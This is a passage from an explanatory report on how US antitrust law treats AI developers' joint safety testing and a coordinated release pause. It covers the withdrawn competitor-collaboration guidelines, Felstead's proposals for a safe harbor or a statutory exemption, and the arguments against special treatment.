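Official encouragement may still help an executive facing prison. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a company prosecuted for polluting a river could try to show that the government's regulations had misled it about the law. A developer would need something similar, such as a clear statement from a responsible official that the agreement was legal. General praise at a White House lunch would almost certainly not be enough. Encouragement could also support the developers' claim that safety was their real motive, but under the engineers' case a sincere motive does not make a restraint lawful.

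### The missing collaboration guidelines

Developers who don't want to ask about a particular plan would normally look for general guidance. From 2000 to 2024 they could have consulted the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the FTC and the Justice Department issued together. The guidelines did not bind courts, but they explained when the agencies would apply the rule of reason to an agreement that might otherwise look automatically illegal. The agreement had to be reasonably necessary to a genuine joint effort, such as shared research, that made the companies more efficient.

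They also described "safety zones" in which the agencies would presume a collaboration lawful. One covered companies with a combined market share of 20% or less. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. Felstead thinks neither would have helped the leading AI developers much. The three developers in the test situations sell most of the leading models, so they would be far outside the first zone.

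The agencies withdrew the guidelines on December 11, 2024, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. They did not replace the guidelines and, according to an article on Mondaq, encouraged businesses to review the statutes and case law. Ferguson was one of two FTC commissioners who voted against the withdrawal.

Under his chairmanship, the FTC has begun work on a replacement. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment for Guidance* announced a joint inquiry into whether new guidance would be useful and what it should contain. The law firm Wiley's *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* (2026) dates the announcement to February 23, 2026. The inquiry covered topics including algorithmic pricing and data sharing. The agencies extended the comment deadline from April 24 to May 21, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

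The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the revision as still in progress on July 1. The agencies were not known to have published new guidelines by early December, so a developer planning a joint safety project can't rely on either the old guidelines or new ones. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a top American official wanted to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. That position is reasonable for an enforcer, but it leaves developers without guidance for planning.

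### Felstead's proposals

Felstead set out several ways to fill this gap in November 2025, ten months before Amodei asked for a waiver. The quickest would be new collaboration guidelines with a safe harbor for joint safety research, or at least a statement that the agencies would judge such research under the rule of reason. A shorter joint policy statement could serve the same purpose, like the one the agencies issued in 2014 to reassure companies that wanted to share information about cyberattacks. Felstead concedes that guidance would not stop private suits and that a new administration could change its priorities.

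Legislation would last longer, and one model is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. The act guarantees the rule of reason for qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting bodies, and those that notify the agencies can limit their liability to actual damages instead of triple damages. Much joint testing would probably qualify already, but a pause would not, because the act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a participant's products. Felstead would add a narrow exception for pauses that respond to defined safety triggers and are transparent, time-limited and open to review.

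The signed agreement meets some of these conditions. It has a trigger and an end date, but nobody outside the three companies reviews it. Felstead's exception would only allow the agreement to be judged under the rule of reason, and the developers would still have to show a benefit to competition. Congress would have to go beyond the exception and specify that protection from cyberattacks counts as a benefit.

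Felstead's other model is the 2015 cybersecurity exemption. The Law Reform Institute, a group that drafts legislation, has adapted it in a draft Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act. The May 2025 version would exempt companies that provide or exchange "information or assistance" to prevent, investigate or mitigate a frontier model risk. The FTC and the Justice Department could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) also support a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation on AI security.

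The May 2025 draft would greatly help the shared testing scheme. It would probably not cover the signed agreement, since a promise to withhold a product is neither information nor, on a natural reading, assistance. Developers might argue that waiting assists a rival that needs time to fix its model. If a court accepted that argument, the exemption would cover nearly any pause. Congress could prevent this by defining "assistance".

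### The case against special treatment

Opponents of an exemption can start from Felstead's concession that it is unclear whether legitimate safety cooperation violates current law, and that courts would quite possibly uphold most of it. If so, an exemption for joint testing or incident reports would mainly reassure the companies' lawyers, and guidance could do that with fewer drawbacks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce put a similar position, that no exemption is needed, to its panel of experts in November.

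An exemption would matter much more for a pause, but the objections to it are also strongest there. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration called the request "moat-digging", which is much the same complaint Ferguson had made about barriers to entry. That complaint fits costly regulation better than a pause that binds only the leading companies.

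Another objection is that competition can make AI safer, because customers who distrust one company's safeguards can move to a rival. This is a good argument for risks that customers can see and mostly bear themselves, but it is much weaker for risks to third parties, such as an attack on a hospital that never bought the model.

Opponents can also point out that Congress could get the same delay without exempting anyone. It could require every developer to hold back models above a danger threshold. A company that obeyed would not be making an agreement with its rivals, and Felstead says that compliance would not violate antitrust law. Such a law would also bind developers that refuse to join a voluntary pause, and public officials rather than the companies would set the threshold and decide when the delay should end. However, a dangerous model may be ready long before Congress agrees on a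 bill. An exemption could be delayed in the same way, since Congress would have to pass it too.
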